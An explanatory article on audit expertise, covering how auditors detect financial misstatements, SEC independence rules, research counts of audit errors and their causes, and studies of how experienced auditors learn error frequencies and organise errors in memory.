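# Audit expertise: what auditors must know to detect financial misstatements

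## What auditors do and what finding a misstatement requires

Audit expertise is the knowledge and skill that auditors use to examine accounts other people prepared. Their central task is to decide whether a company's financial statements contain material misstatements. Since the 1980s, accounting researchers have run experiments on what auditors know about misstatements, how they learn it, and whether years of experience make them better at finding misstatements.

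Financial statements are the accounts a company publishes at least once a year. The income statement reports sales, costs and profit over a period. The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on the last day of that period, including inventory (unsold goods), receivables (money customers owe the company) and payables (money the company owes its suppliers). Management prepares the statements from the company's bookkeeping records and is responsible for them.

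A misstatement is a wrong, missing or misleading amount or disclosure in financial statements. An error is an unintentional misstatement, though many older studies use the word for any misstatement. Fraud is an intentional misstatement, and whoever commits it usually tries to conceal it. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to influence the decisions of people who use the statements, such as lenders and investors. Auditors do not try to find every small mistake, and a $300 mistake in a company that earns $1 million can go uncorrected.

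### How an audit runs

Auditors begin by learning how the business works and where its accounts are most likely to be wrong, and US rules require them to base the rest of the audit on that assessment. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, describes the requirements in an alert on auditing revenue (CAQ, 2019). Auditors must consider which types of misstatement a risk could produce and how likely and how large each would be, and they must get more persuasive evidence where the risk is higher.

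The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the audits of US listed companies, describes the kinds of test auditors can use in its evidence standard, *AS 1105*. In tests of controls, auditors check whether the company's own safeguards work, for instance whether someone authorised each payment. In analytical procedures, they compare recorded figures or ratios with what they expect and investigate the differences. In tests of details, they examine single items by inspecting an invoice, writing to a customer to confirm a debt, recalculating a total, or repeating a procedure that the company's staff performed. Questioning the company's staff also yields evidence, but never enough by itself. Auditors usually test a sample. They give more weight to evidence from a knowledgeable outsider than from inside the company, and more to an original document than to a copy.

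Auditors record each test, with the evidence and the conclusion, in documents called workpapers. Junior auditors, called staff, do most of the detailed testing. A senior runs the daily work and checks what the staff produce, a manager oversees the whole engagement and often several others, and a partner takes responsibility for it. These ranks can be only a few years apart. *Audit Category Knowledge as a Precondition to Learning from Experience* (Bonner, Libby and Nelson, 1997) describes a study in which the median experience was one year for staff auditors and five years for managers. Once the reviews are done, the auditors add up the misstatements they have found and ask management to correct them. The partner then signs an opinion on whether the financial statements present the company's position fairly in all material respects.

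Auditors classify possible errors by transaction cycle and by audit objective. A transaction cycle is a group of related transactions and accounts, such as sales and the cash that customers pay for them. An audit objective is the property of an account that a test examines: validity (the item is real), valuation (the amount is right) or proper cutoff (the item falls in the right period). Bonner and colleagues used nine errors, one for each combination of three cycles and three objectives.

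| Audit objective | Sales and receipts | Inventory and purchases | Investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper cutoff | Next year's sales included in this year's | Raw materials wrongly shown as arriving after year-end | Treasury bill purchases recorded in the wrong year |
| Validity | Bills to real customers booked twice | More finished goods recorded than arrived | Fictitious investments in the balance |
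| Valuation | Bad debts underestimated | Obsolete stock kept at too high a value | Securities not written down when their market price fell |

The PCAOB calls these properties "assertions" and lists five: existence or occurrence, completeness, valuation or allocation, rights and obligations, and presentation and disclosure. It lets auditors use a different list, provided it is good enough to identify the types of misstatement that could arise, so textbooks and firms do not all use the same one.

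### A worked example

Suppose a wholesaler of garden tools has earned a gross margin of 30 per cent for years, meaning that 30 per cent of its sales remain after it has paid for the goods it sold. The auditor knows of no reason for the margin to change. This year's records show sales of $10.5 million and a cost of sales of $7.0 million, which gives a gross margin of 33.3 per cent. After $2.5 million of other expenses, the company reports a profit of $1.0 million.

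To see what could produce that figure, the auditor has to know how transactions are recorded. Every transaction affects at least two accounts. A sale on credit adds the same amount to sales and to receivables, and a purchase on credit adds the same amount to purchases and to payables. Once a year, this wholesaler calculates its cost of sales by adding purchases to opening inventory and subtracting the inventory its staff count in the warehouse on the last day. Inflating sales, leaving out purchases or inflating the count will therefore raise the margin.

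The auditor lists possible explanations for the higher margin. The company may have recorded $500,000 of January's sales in December, while the goods were still in the warehouse and included in the count. It may have booked $500,000 of sales twice. It may have left out $350,000 of purchases even though staff had counted the goods, or the count may be $350,000 too high. There may also be no misstatement, because a price rise of 5 per cent would have had the same effect on the margin.

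All five explanations lead to the same recorded income statement. They part on the balance sheet. In a normal year, say, receivables come to 10 per cent of sales, inventory to 20 per cent of the cost of sales, and payables to 10 per cent of purchases, which roughly equal the cost of sales. The recorded balances, in millions of dollars, would then be these:

| Explanation | Receivables | Inventory | Payables |
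|---|---|---|---|
| Real price rise of 5 per cent | 1.05 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Sales recorded early | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Sales booked twice | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Purchases omitted | 1.05 | 1.47 | 0.39 |
| Inventory count too high | 1.05 | 1.82 | 0.74 |

If the books show receivables of $1.5 million with inventory and payables at their usual level, the two remaining explanations are that the company recorded sales early or recorded them twice. No ratio built from these totals can distinguish them, so the auditor has to check the documents. If the company recorded sales early, the last invoices of December will match shipping papers dated January. If it recorded sales twice, two invoices will lead back to one shipment, and the duplicates will stay on the list of unpaid bills because customers pay only once. In both cases, customers who received a letter asking them to confirm the debt would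 deny owing the money, but their replies might not show which error had occurred. Either way, the true profit is $500,000, half of what the company reported, so the misstatement is clearly material.

The auditor needed three kinds of knowledge to find this misstatement. One was how entries flow through accounts, because the signs of a misstatement depend on how the books are kept. If the wholesaler had recorded the cost of each item when it was sold, it would have recorded $350,000 of cost with the early sales and the margin would have stayed at 30 per cent. The sign of trouble would instead have been $350,000 of goods in the warehouse that the inventory records no longer included.

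Knowing which errors are common helps auditors decide which candidate error to pursue first and, at the planning stage, where to spend their hours. Bonner and colleagues give the example that if errors are more prevalent in inventory than in other cycles, auditors should give it relatively more time, other things being equal. Those other things include how long each test takes, how well it works and how much legal liability a missed error would bring. Error frequencies have to come from cases because they can't be derived from the rules of bookkeeping, and researchers have gone through audit files to count the errors that audits found.

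The auditor must also know which test would expose which error. For example, a sample of recorded payables cannot contain an invoice that the company failed to record. To find omitted purchases, the auditor has to start with delivery records or payments made after year-end and trace them to the ledger. The PCAOB says that the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether the auditor designed the test to find overstatement or understatement.

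A bookkeeper with twenty years at the wholesaler would probably follow the entries faster than any auditor, but she may never have seen another company's errors and has had little reason to design a test that would catch her own.

### Preparing accounts, preparing audit work, reviewing audit work

Preparing accounts, preparing audit work and reviewing audit work are easy to confuse. The company's own staff prepare the accounts. This rests on bookkeeping, which CPA Ontario, the Canadian province's accountancy body, describes as collecting, classifying, summarising and processing data to create accounting records. An auditor prepares audit work by carrying out a test on those accounts and documenting it. In audit research, "preparer" normally means this auditor, not the company's bookkeeper. A more senior auditor reviews the work by reading the workpapers and deciding whether the test was the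 right one and supports its conclusion.

The company, the staff auditor and the reviewer can each make a different kind of mistake. In the example, the company records a January sale in December's books. The staff auditor errs by sampling invoices from November, where no such sale could turn up, and concluding that cutoff is fine. The reviewer, who may never look at an invoice, has to notice that the sample came from the wrong month.

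For listed companies in the United States, the law separates the first activity from the other two. Under Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an accounting firm is not independent of an audit client if, during the audit and engagement period, it keeps the client's accounting records, prepares the statements the client files, or originates the data underlying them. The rule makes an exception if it is reasonable to conclude that the results will not be audited. One reason given in the rule's opening note is that accountants should not audit their own work. For the same reason, someone who leaves a client to join its audit firm may not help audit any period in which he or she worked for the client.

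In *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017), SEC staff extend the bookkeeping rule to helping a client prepare its statements, even by supplying templates. They allow no exception for a subsidiary too small to matter, because deciding that it is too small is already an audit judgment. A firm that kept a client's books in one year can never audit that year.

The bans on such services do not, however, cover companies that the firm does not audit, as the SEC noted when it adopted them in 2000. Rules also differ between rule-makers. An older comparison by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, described the federal government's audit rules as more restrictive on bookkeeping than its own. The SEC's rules may themselves change. Its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said in July 2026 that a proposal could come in 2027 at the earliest, according to CAQ's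 *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026). A month earlier, he had denied that the SEC was trying to weaken the rules, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (2026).

The rules forbid auditors to produce the accounts of a client they audit, but licensing bodies require them to know how accounts are produced. One US state's requirements, which Slippery Rock University reproduces, include university study with a concentration in accounting or its equivalent, two years of accounting experience, and an examination in accounting and reporting as well as in auditing. Auditors also do some accounting work themselves in certain audit tests, such as recalculating a figure or repeating a procedure from scratch.

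Bonner and colleagues point out that new auditors practice by carrying out tests and review other people's tests only after promotion. To find out whether preparing work makes auditors better at reviewing it, researchers have compared auditors who prepared a piece of work with auditors who reviewed it. But almost all the participants in these experiments knew some bookkeeping, so the results provide little evidence about how well a reviewer without that knowledge would do.

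### A model of what makes a good judgment

Early research on audit judgment often compared experienced auditors with inexperienced ones, expecting the experienced auditors to perform better, but found no consistent difference. Robert Libby's chapter *The role of knowledge and memory in audit judgment* (1995) presents this as an anomaly because firms paid experienced auditors more and gave them what looked like harder tasks. Researchers responded by asking what knowledge each task requires, when and how well auditors normally acquire it, and how they apply it.

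The framework most of them came to use is that of Libby and Luft (1993), in *Determinants of judgment performance in accounting settings*. In outline it has two parts:

knowledge = *f*(experience, ability)

performance = *g*(knowledge, ability, motivation, environment)

Ability means general capacities such as reasoning and problem solving. More able people learn more from a case and do more with what they have learned. Motivation covers effort and whatever drives it. Environment covers the conditions of the work, such as time pressure, checklists or the prospect of a review. Experience includes more than the cases an auditor handles in person. According to Bonner and colleagues, auditors also learn how often errors occur from remarks by superiors, talk with colleagues about other audits, and case materials from training.

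The second line does not include experience. Years of service help only through the knowledge auditors gain from them, and only when that knowledge is what the task requires. An auditor who has spent a decade on banks may have learned very little about cutoff errors at a wholesaler. If this account is right, the uneven results of the early studies are roughly what we should expect.

The model is loose as a theory because the functions *f* and *g* have no stated form, and a researcher can use the four determinants to explain nearly any result after the fact. It can be tested to some extent when the researcher names the relevant knowledge beforehand and measures it separately from years of service. Hunton, Wier and Stone also applied the model outside auditing. In *Succeeding in managerial accounting. Part 2*, they used the performance evaluations of 2,941 managerial accountants to examine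 whether the knowledge, ability and experience that people need depend on their rank.

An employer's evaluation of an auditor does not establish whether the auditor's judgments are correct, and in auditing the correct answer is often hard to determine. Bonner (1990) observed that many audit tasks have no objective standard of performance, and that firms and standard-setters had used the judgments of experienced auditors instead. A study of whether experience helps cannot use that standard, because it assumes that experienced auditors are right. One solution is for researchers to plant errors, known as seeded errors, in a set of accounts or workpapers, so that they know what there is to find and can score who finds it.

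## Which errors auditors find and whether they know how often each occurs

Planted errors don't show how often each error occurs in real accounts. In the 1970s, researchers were testing whether a sample of items could reliably estimate an account's true balance. The answer depended on how many items were wrong and by how much, and hardly anyone had figures, so researchers began counting the errors in audit files. Caster, Massey and Wright (2000), in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*, trace the later counts back to this work on sampling. In one early count, Ramage, Krieger and Spero (1979) examined 97 audits by a single firm. Errors in receivables were infrequent and tended to overstate the balance. Errors in inventory were more frequent, mostly small, and included both overstatements and understatements.

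### What the audit files contain

Hylas and Ashton (1982), in *Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors*, also asked why errors had happened and what had first alerted the auditors. They collected 281 errors that had required adjustments to the financial statements, from 152 audits by Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co., a forerunner of KPMG. The accounts most often affected were inventory, receivables, payables, and property, plant and equipment. Only about 9 per cent of the errors exceeded 2 per cent of the company's total assets. Overstatements and understatements of income were about evenly balanced. Error rates were higher for smaller clients and varied a good deal between industries.

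The two causes of errors that stood out were client staff who were inexperienced or did not know enough accounting, and problems with cutoff and accruals (entries for costs or income not yet paid).

Auditors first noticed many of the errors through procedures much less formal than detailed tests, such as talking to the client's staff, spotting an odd ratio, or remembering what had gone wrong the year before. Researchers call these attention-directing procedures. They show the auditor where to look, but the auditor usually still has to check the documents to establish what happened. According to Caster and colleagues, these procedures signalled at least a third of the adjustments in each of three large counts, including this one.

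Wright and Ashton (1989), in *Identifying Audit Adjustments with Attention-Directing Procedures*, repeated the exercise with audits from 1984 and 1985. Austen, Eilifsen and Messier (2003), in *Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology*, used the same categories for audits of 1997 accounts. The six largest audit firms in Norway supplied completed questionnaires on 58 audits in which the auditors had found misstatements. For each audit, the audit team described the five largest misstatements and what had first revealed them.

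| What first signalled the misstatement | Wright and Ashton, 1984–85 (%) | Norwegian audits, 1997 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the client | 13.3 | 14.2 |
| Analytical procedures | 15.5 | 7.8 |
| Expectations from the prior year | 21.5 | 6.9 |
| Tests of details: analysis and review | 28.7 | 40.8 |
| Tests of details: documents | 9.1 | 11.9 |
| Tests of details: arithmetic | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| Confirmations from outsiders | not reported | 5.0 |
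| Watching the inventory count | not reported | 3.2 |
| Other | 2.2 | 0.9 |

The share of errors signalled by attention-directing procedures fell from 50 to 29 per cent. Austen and colleagues link the fall to computers. All the Norwegian clients had at least partly computerised accounting, and when auditors chose not to rely on the controls built into those systems, they usually said that detailed testing was more efficient or more effective.

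That explanation is shaky. Within the Norwegian sample, the two kinds of procedure were just as likely to reveal a misstatement in computerised parts of the business as in the rest, whereas we would expect a difference if computers had driven the change. Austen and colleagues also note that Houghton and Fogarty (1991) had already found that detailed tests caught as many misstatements as they did in Norway. Differences between firms, countries and ways of asking the question could explain much of the gap.

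The causes of misstatements also changed, which may matter more to an auditor trying to learn from experience. Bell and colleagues (1998) collected their data in 1988, when only 56 per cent of the audits in their study were of computerised companies. Austen and colleagues asked similar questions about the 1997 audits, and auditors could name several causes for one misstatement.

| Cause the auditors named | 1988 data (%) | Norwegian audits, 1997 (%) |
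|---|---|---|
| Someone worked out a figure by hand and got it wrong | 39.7 | 7.8 |
| Auditor disagreed with management's judgment | 26.1 | 16.5 |
| The appropriate control was missing | 24.1 | 47.3 |
| Controls were poorly designed | 13.0 | 27.6 |
| Accounting staff had too much work | 11.0 | 22.9 |

Auditors traced only 2 per cent of the Norwegian misstatements to the computer system itself. They more often blamed missing controls, to which they attributed 53 per cent of misstatements in computerised processes and 37 per cent elsewhere. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the auditors made these diagnoses themselves, partly from memory, but faulty memory is unlikely to explain a drop from 40 to 8 per cent. An auditor who had learned in 1988 that slips in hand calculation were the most common cause of misstatements would have been out of date nine years later.

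How often each kind of error occurs also depends on the account. Caster and colleagues reviewed the counts and found fair agreement that errors in sales and receivables tend to be overstatements, while errors in payables and the cost of goods sold tend to be understatements. The studies disagree about inventory. The patterns also do not hold everywhere. Chan and Mo (1998) found that local Chinese companies operating in Hong Kong tended to overstate payables, because their controls did not account for the local practice of paying suppliers in advance.

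### How many errors one auditor meets

The 1982 count averaged about 1.8 errors per audit (281 errors in 152 audits). At that rate, an auditor who works on five audits a year and learns of every error her team finds would see about nine errors a year. If these were spread evenly over the nine kinds of error in the scheme (three cycles by three objectives), she would see one of each kind.

An auditor who has seen one error of each kind can infer almost nothing about which is more common. Suppose she sees an average of nine errors a year, and that cutoff errors in sales make up 20 per cent of all errors and duplicate billings 10 per cent. She can then expect to see 1.8 cutoff errors and 0.9 duplicate billings a year. If errors occur independently, so that the yearly numbers follow a Poisson distribution, there is a 41 per cent chance that she will see at least as many duplicate billings as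 cutoff errors in a year. Over five years the chance is still 13 per cent. Many of the differences that matter in planning will be smaller than this twofold one.

Other counts give higher figures.

| Audit files | Audits | Misstatements | Average per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peat Marwick (Hylas and Ashton, 1982) | 152 | 281 | 1.8 |
| Arthur Andersen (Kreutzfeldt and Wallace, 1986) | 260 | 1,506 | 5.8 |
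| Deloitte Haskins & Sells (Houghton and Fogarty, 1991) | 480 | 2,272 | 4.7 |
| Six firms in Norway, 1997 accounts | 58 | 717 | 12.4 |

Much of the spread probably comes from what each researcher counted. The 1982 figure covers only errors that required an adjustment. The Norwegian figure includes misstatements that the auditors let pass, 115 entries that only moved an amount from one line to another, and 180 corrections that the client had requested. It leaves out five audits in which the auditors found nothing. Of the five largest misstatements on each Norwegian audit, companies corrected a total of 158, or 2.7 per audit, which is not far from the American figure. Austen and colleagues compared their results with Eilifsen and Messier's (2000) research review and concluded that an unusually high share of their audits, 67 per cent, had five or more misstatements.

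Even a higher discovery rate would leave the auditor with few examples. The Norwegian teams discovered 537 misstatements themselves, about nine per audit. At that rate, our auditor would find as many in one year as she would in five at the 1982 rate, so after that year she would still have a 13 per cent chance of misjudging which of those two errors is more common. The typical misstatement she found would also be too small to matter by itself. Companies in the Norwegian sample corrected misstatements averaging $280,500 and left uncorrected ones averaging $136,900, while the average materiality threshold was $373,000.

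Small misstatements can add up to a material amount. Kinney and Martin (1994) combined nine studies covering more than 1,500 audits and found that the adjustments, taken together, lowered earnings and assets by two to eight times the smallest material amount. So an auditor can do valuable work on nearly every engagement and still see few instances of any particular error.

An auditor also learns about errors from colleagues, but people probably retell unusual cases more readily than dull ones. A duplicate billing that nearly ended in court may come up in conversation more often than fifty late invoices.

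### The errors that nobody found

All these counts include only misstatements that auditors detected, yet researchers have used them to describe misstatements in general. This weakness is the central subject of a review by Caster and two colleagues, one of whom, Arnold Wright, had co-written the 1989 count. They distinguish how errors arise from how auditors detect them. A company's staff, systems and incentives produce errors, but which ones the auditor finds depends on how she assesses the risks, which tests she plans and how well she carries them out. If any of these steps goes wrong, the errors recorded in the audit file can differ in number and kind from those in the accounts.

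The best evidence comes from experiments with confirmations, the letters that auditors send to customers about their debts. Researchers changed the balances in some letters and recorded which customers objected. At the Michigan State University Credit Union, Warren (1974) raised or lowered about 70 per cent of the sampled balances by 5 or 10 per cent. In Caster's 1990 experiment, customers reported only 47 per cent of the planted errors. Across five such studies, customers were more likely to report errors that overstated their debts than errors that understated them.

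If customers report overstatements more often than understatements, the auditor's count of errors will be distorted. Suppose receivables contain 50 overstatements and 50 understatements, and customers report 60 per cent of the overstatements and 34 per cent of the understatements. (These rates are invented, but they average out at Caster's 47 per cent.) The auditor will hear of 30 overstatements and 17 understatements, so 64 per cent of the errors she records will be overstatements, when the true figure is 50 per cent. This difference in reporting could partly explain the well-known finding that receivables are usually overstated.

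Confirmations first signalled only 5 per cent of the Norwegian misstatements, so biased replies can't have distorted the overall count much, though they may have distorted the figures for receivables. Caster and colleagues acknowledge that other tests, such as tracing customers' later payments, might catch the understatements that confirmations miss, but nobody had checked. They also found little research on the reliability of most other kinds of audit evidence, including the inventory count.

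Counts of the errors that auditors find may also be circular. An auditor who judges an account to be low-risk may test it lightly and find few errors, which will then seem to confirm that such accounts are safe. How serious this problem is depends on whether auditors adjust their tests to the risks. Mock and Wright (1993, 1999) found that auditors did so only weakly, and that more than two-thirds of the audits studied used a standard programme of tests. If that is typical, the counts are less circular than they would otherwise be, but they still omit errors that the standard programme cannot catch.

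Caster and colleagues propose comparing the results of several methods. Researchers could plant errors of a chosen size and direction in simulated accounts and see which ones each audit test catches. They could check every transaction in an account that auditors have already tested in the usual way, to see what the auditors missed. They could also study errors that surfaced later, through lawsuits or when a company had to restate its accounts. Checking every transaction is the most convincing of these methods because it uses real errors, but it is expensive, and a firm that takes part risks learning that it signed off on accounts that were wrong.

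Undetected errors make the published figures doubtful, and they are also missing from what an auditor learns on the job. Even if she remembered every error her team found, she would know only the frequency of detected errors. If her firm's tests are poor at finding unrecorded purchases, she will come to believe that unrecorded purchases are rare.

### What auditors know about frequencies

Robert Libby was among the first to test whether auditors use such knowledge. His paper *Availability and the Generation of Hypotheses in Analytical Review* (1985) examined the explanations auditors propose when a ratio moves unexpectedly. "Availability" is the psychologists' term for how easily something comes to mind. According to Bonner and colleagues, auditors more often proposed the errors they judged to be more frequent. Libby and Frederick (1990) found the same. *Knowledge Structure and the Estimation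 of Conditional Probabilities in Audit Planning* (Nelson, Libby and Bonner, 1995) points out that a frequent error may simply come to mind first, without the auditor deliberately considering its frequency. However, Waller (1990), who had auditors think aloud, found that experienced ones sometimes weighed frequencies consciously.

These results link auditors' beliefs about how common errors are to the errors they propose, but they do not establish that the beliefs are right. An auditor who wrongly thinks that obsolete stock is the most common error will propose it and still fit Libby's pattern.

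One auditor's caseload is too small to teach accurately how often each error occurs, and giving auditors published counts may not solve the problem. Butt (1988) compared frequencies that people learned from individual cases with frequencies they learned from summaries, with discouraging results for summaries. According to Bonner and colleagues, people tend to learn frequencies less accurately from summary statistics than from cases, and can use what they learn in fewer kinds of thinking.

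A theory of memory that Bonner and colleagues describe offers a likely reason. Each event a person experiences leaves its own record in memory, and people judge how common something is by, in effect, comparing the number of records. Twelve cutoff errors leave twelve records, while a line in a training manual stating that 12 per cent of errors involve cutoff may leave only one, which may not come to mind when the auditor is puzzling over a gross margin. Later experiments cast doubt on psychologists' earlier view that people store frequencies automatically, whatever their ability or effort, partly because people keep track of frequencies better for categories they already use.

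Auditors learn better from real cases than from summaries, but they encounter real cases too slowly, while a summary can pool thousands of audits. Firms could show trainees a long run of individual cases in realistic proportions. Caster and colleagues would be more comfortable giving auditors summaries drawn from audit files if someone first showed that the files reflect actual error rates.

In *Experience and Error Frequency Knowledge as Potential Determinants of Audit Expertise*, Alison Ashton (1991) tested whether auditors know the relative frequencies of errors and whether experience explains the differences among auditors. (She is not the Ashton of the 1982 and 1989 counts.) Caster and colleagues report that she found auditors did not have very accurate knowledge of relative frequencies, whatever their level of experience. They suggest that this may be partly because auditors do not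 often encounter errors.

This is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic above. Auditors see more examples of errors as they gain experience, but they see them slowly and across a changing set of clients, while the frequencies change over time. They also get little feedback on whether their sense of the frequencies is right.

To judge whether an auditor's estimate of how often an error occurs is wrong, researchers need the true frequency, and the only large source of such figures is audit files, which have the gaps already described. An auditor who disagrees with the files might be closer to the truth, but this is probably true of few auditors, because their own experience comes from the same detected errors.

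Houghton and Fogarty found that auditors who had served a client for longer were better at predicting where its accounts would be risky, because they knew its earlier errors. Such knowledge is useful, since expectations from the prior year had signalled more than a fifth of the misstatements in Wright and Ashton's data. But only about 10 per cent of the 2,272 misstatements in Houghton and Fogarty's own sample belonged to a group that auditors could have predicted from earlier errors and from knowledge of the industry and the business. A far larger group, 64 per cent, came from transactions that the company did not process in a routine, systematic way. An auditor who knew only that would have a decent idea of where to spend her time, even without knowing how often individual errors occur.

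### Putting frequencies to use in a plan

Before testing begins, auditors usually divide their hours cycle by cycle. For sales and receipts, the planner has to decide how much time to give to cutoff, validity and valuation. She therefore needs conditional probabilities, such as the probability that an error is a cutoff error given that it occurred in the sales cycle.

This is easy to confuse with the reverse question. Suppose that past audits of similar companies produced 100 errors, 40 of them in sales and receipts, and that 20 of those 40 concerned cutoff. Suppose the other cycles produced another 5 cutoff errors. Then

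P(cutoff | sales) = 20/40 = 50%

P(sales | cutoff) = 20/25 = 80%

By the first figure, half of the likely errors in the sales cycle concern cutoff, so cutoff deserves a good share of the hours for that cycle. The second figure is the share of cutoff errors that occur in the sales cycle, 80 per cent, and the planner can use it to choose which cycle to check if she is worried about cutoff. If she uses 80 per cent where she needs 50, she will spend too long on cutoff and too little on whether the sales are real.

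Nelson and colleagues tested whether auditors can make the first kind of estimate. They recruited 47 auditors from one large firm, with an average of 3.3 years' experience, during a training course. The auditors viewed errors one at a time on computers. The researchers had set how often each kind appeared, so in this study they could compare the auditors' answers with a true figure. The auditors then estimated probabilities in both directions and allocated audit hours, either across cycles for one objective or across objectives for one cycle.

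The frequencies on the screen influenced the auditors' estimates of which cycle an error came from, given the objective it violated, but not the estimates a planner needs, of which objective an error violates, given the cycle. The allocation of hours followed the same pattern. A simple failure to learn does not explain this difference, because the auditors estimated unconditional frequencies equally well for cycles and for objectives. Nelson and colleagues attribute it to experienced auditors grouping errors in memory first by objective and then by cycle.

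So even an auditor who has seen enough errors to know how often each occurs may fail to use that knowledge in the form her audit plan requires. The experiment was artificial, since real auditors don't view a series of errors on a screen and then plan an audit minutes later. But these conditions probably helped the participants, because the examples were fresh and came without the year's wait that can separate them in practice.

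### When the actual error is a rare one

When an auditor investigates a discrepancy, her sense of which errors are common can hinder her. Joseph, Heiman-Hoffman and Moser (1995), in *The Impact of an Auditor's Initial Hypothesis on Subsequent Performance*, used nearly the same puzzle as the one about the garden-tool wholesaler. They showed auditors figures in which sales and receivables were both too high and asked for a first guess at the error. Half then received further information that fitted a very frequent error, sales recorded in the wrong period. The other half received information that fitted an infrequent one, sales recorded twice.

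Auditors who started with the cutoff error did best when it was the right answer but worst when the sales had been booked twice, because the first guess made it harder to change to a better one. Those who started with a less frequent error did moderately well in both cases.

In principle, a first guess should not do this harm. Suppose cutoff errors are four times as common as duplicate billings, so the auditor starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of cutoff. She then finds two invoices that trace to the same shipment. Suppose this finding is 20 times as likely with duplicate billing as with a cutoff error. The odds become 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, in favour of duplicate billing. She was right to start with cutoff but should now drop it, which participants in the experiment had trouble doing.

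The auditors chose their own first guesses, so those who proposed the cutoff error may have differed from the rest in other ways, for instance by being more conventional thinkers. However, the researchers controlled which information each half received, and a general lack of skill would not explain why the same first guess went with the best results in one half and the worst in the other.

Starting with the common error can still be the better policy on average. Imagine that auditors who start with cutoff identify 80 per cent of cutoff errors but only 30 per cent of duplicate billings, while the others identify 60 per cent of each. (The figures are again invented.) If *p* is the share of cases in which cutoff is the actual error, starting with cutoff wins when

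80*p* + 30(1 − *p*) > 60,

that is, when *p* is above 0.6. With cutoff errors four times as common as duplicates, *p* is 0.8, and the auditors who start with cutoff find 70 per cent of the errors against 60 for the others.

That comparison treats all missed errors as equally serious, which they seldom are in an audit. An error caused by a late invoice usually corrects itself in the following year's accounts. Fraud is rare, and the person committing it has every reason to make it look like a common, innocent mistake. An auditor who is slow to abandon the usual explanation is therefore most likely to miss the errors that do the most harm.

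## How experienced auditors organise errors in memory

When auditors plan one transaction cycle at a time, they fail to use the error frequencies they have seen. Nelson and colleagues attributed this to how auditors group errors in memory. Psychologists call such a grouping a knowledge structure. It describes which items a person stores together and which features the person uses first to group them.

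Two auditors can know the same nine errors and organise them differently. One might group them by transaction cycle first, so that duplicate billings sit next to sales recorded early. The other might group them by audit objective first, so that duplicate billings sit next to fictitious investments, because in both cases the books record something that isn't real. Suppose both auditors look into the garden-tool wholesaler's high margin and think first of sales recorded early. The one who groups by cycle will probably think next of other errors in sales, while the one who groups by objective will probably think of other items that could be recorded in the wrong year, such as deliveries.

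### How researchers measure it

The usual method is a sorting task, in which participants receive a set of errors on cards or on a screen and group those that belong together. They choose the basis for grouping in a free sort, while in a directed sort the researcher gives them one, such as transaction cycles.

Nelson and colleagues asked auditors to sort nine errors freely into three groups. They scored each of the 36 possible pairs of errors 1 if the auditor had put both in the same group and 0 if not. They correlated these scores with those that a perfect sort by objective or by cycle would produce. An auditor who sorts purely by objective gets a correlation of 1 with objective and −0.33 with cycle. The second correlation is negative because no two errors share both an objective and a cycle, so a sort by cycle would separate every pair she groups together.

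Recall tasks are less direct. Participants write down what they remember, and the researcher looks at how much they recall and which items they list consecutively, on the assumption that people retrieve together what they store together. Choo and Trotman (1991) used this method in *The Relationship between Knowledge Structure and Judgments for Experienced and Inexperienced Auditors*. They studied memory because they thought decision makers rely on it to interpret new evidence, so biases in what they retrieve may lead them to wrong decisions.

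### From wording to meaning

Frederick, Heiman-Hoffman and Libby (1994), in *The Structure of Auditors' Knowledge of Financial Statement Errors*, gave a card-sorting task to audit managers, staff auditors and auditing students. The directed sorts used 35 errors. Managers grouped the errors by meaning. Students could not do this by either transaction cycle or audit objective, and instead grouped errors with similar wording. Two inventory errors in the study's nine-error set show how wording can mislead. Both contain the word "received", but one concerns raw materials recorded in the wrong period and the other concerns finished goods that never arrived.

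Staff auditors sorted errors by cycle almost exactly as the managers did. When they sorted by audit objective, their categories differed from the managers' and were closer to those in textbooks and auditing standards. Frederick and colleagues point out that staff have less experience of planning tests, which auditors organise by objective. They add that the managers' categories appeared to reflect planning and testing as well as the written standards.

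The researchers had no correct answer to compare the managers' groupings with. They found the categories in the standards and textbooks incomplete and inconsistent, so the managers' departures from them could well be improvements, but could also be habits of their firms. The contrast with the students is more convincing because grouping errors by shared words would be useless in an audit.

Bonner and colleagues suggest several reasons why auditors learn these categories late. Textbooks and firms teach different lists of objectives. Courses also apply the same categories to controls, risks and tests, which may interfere with learning how they apply to errors. On the job, a new auditor's tests give only indirect evidence of the kind of error involved, and a reviewer may comment late or never mention the category. Novices in many fields also tend to notice surface features before meaningful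 ones.

### What experience adds

Tubbs (1992), in *The Effect of Experience on the Auditor's Organization and Amount of Knowledge*, measured both how much auditors know and how they organise that knowledge. He gave 95 participants at four levels of experience 15 minutes to list as many possible errors as they could in the sales, receivables and cash receipts of a typical wholesaler or manufacturer. Participants with more audit experience listed more errors, including more atypical ones, and fewer incorrect items. Knowing atypical errors matters when the actual error is rare, because an auditor can't switch to an explanation she hasn't thought of.

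In another task, Tubbs asked participants to make predictions about errors from some of their features. The task tested whether they paid attention to the control objective an error violated and the department where it occurred, which are both connected with the error's cause. Both mattered to participants, but only the objective appeared to matter more as experience grew.

Tubbs compared different people at each rank rather than following the same people through their careers. Because firms promote some auditors and lose others, part of the difference between ranks may have existed before the auditors gained their experience. Selection is unlikely to explain all of it, since newcomers have had little chance to hear of unusual errors, but we cannot use the study to estimate how much an average auditor learns in a year.

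Libby and Frederick (1990), in *Experience and the Ability to Explain Audit Findings*, studied how auditors use their knowledge of possible errors to explain a puzzling figure. Bonner and colleagues cite this study and Tubbs's as evidence that experienced auditors, unlike inexperienced ones, use their categories of errors to draw on past cases when they propose explanations or judge how probable an error is. Experience seems to give auditors both a sense of which errors are frequent and categories to search, so that thinking of one possible error can lead them to a related one.

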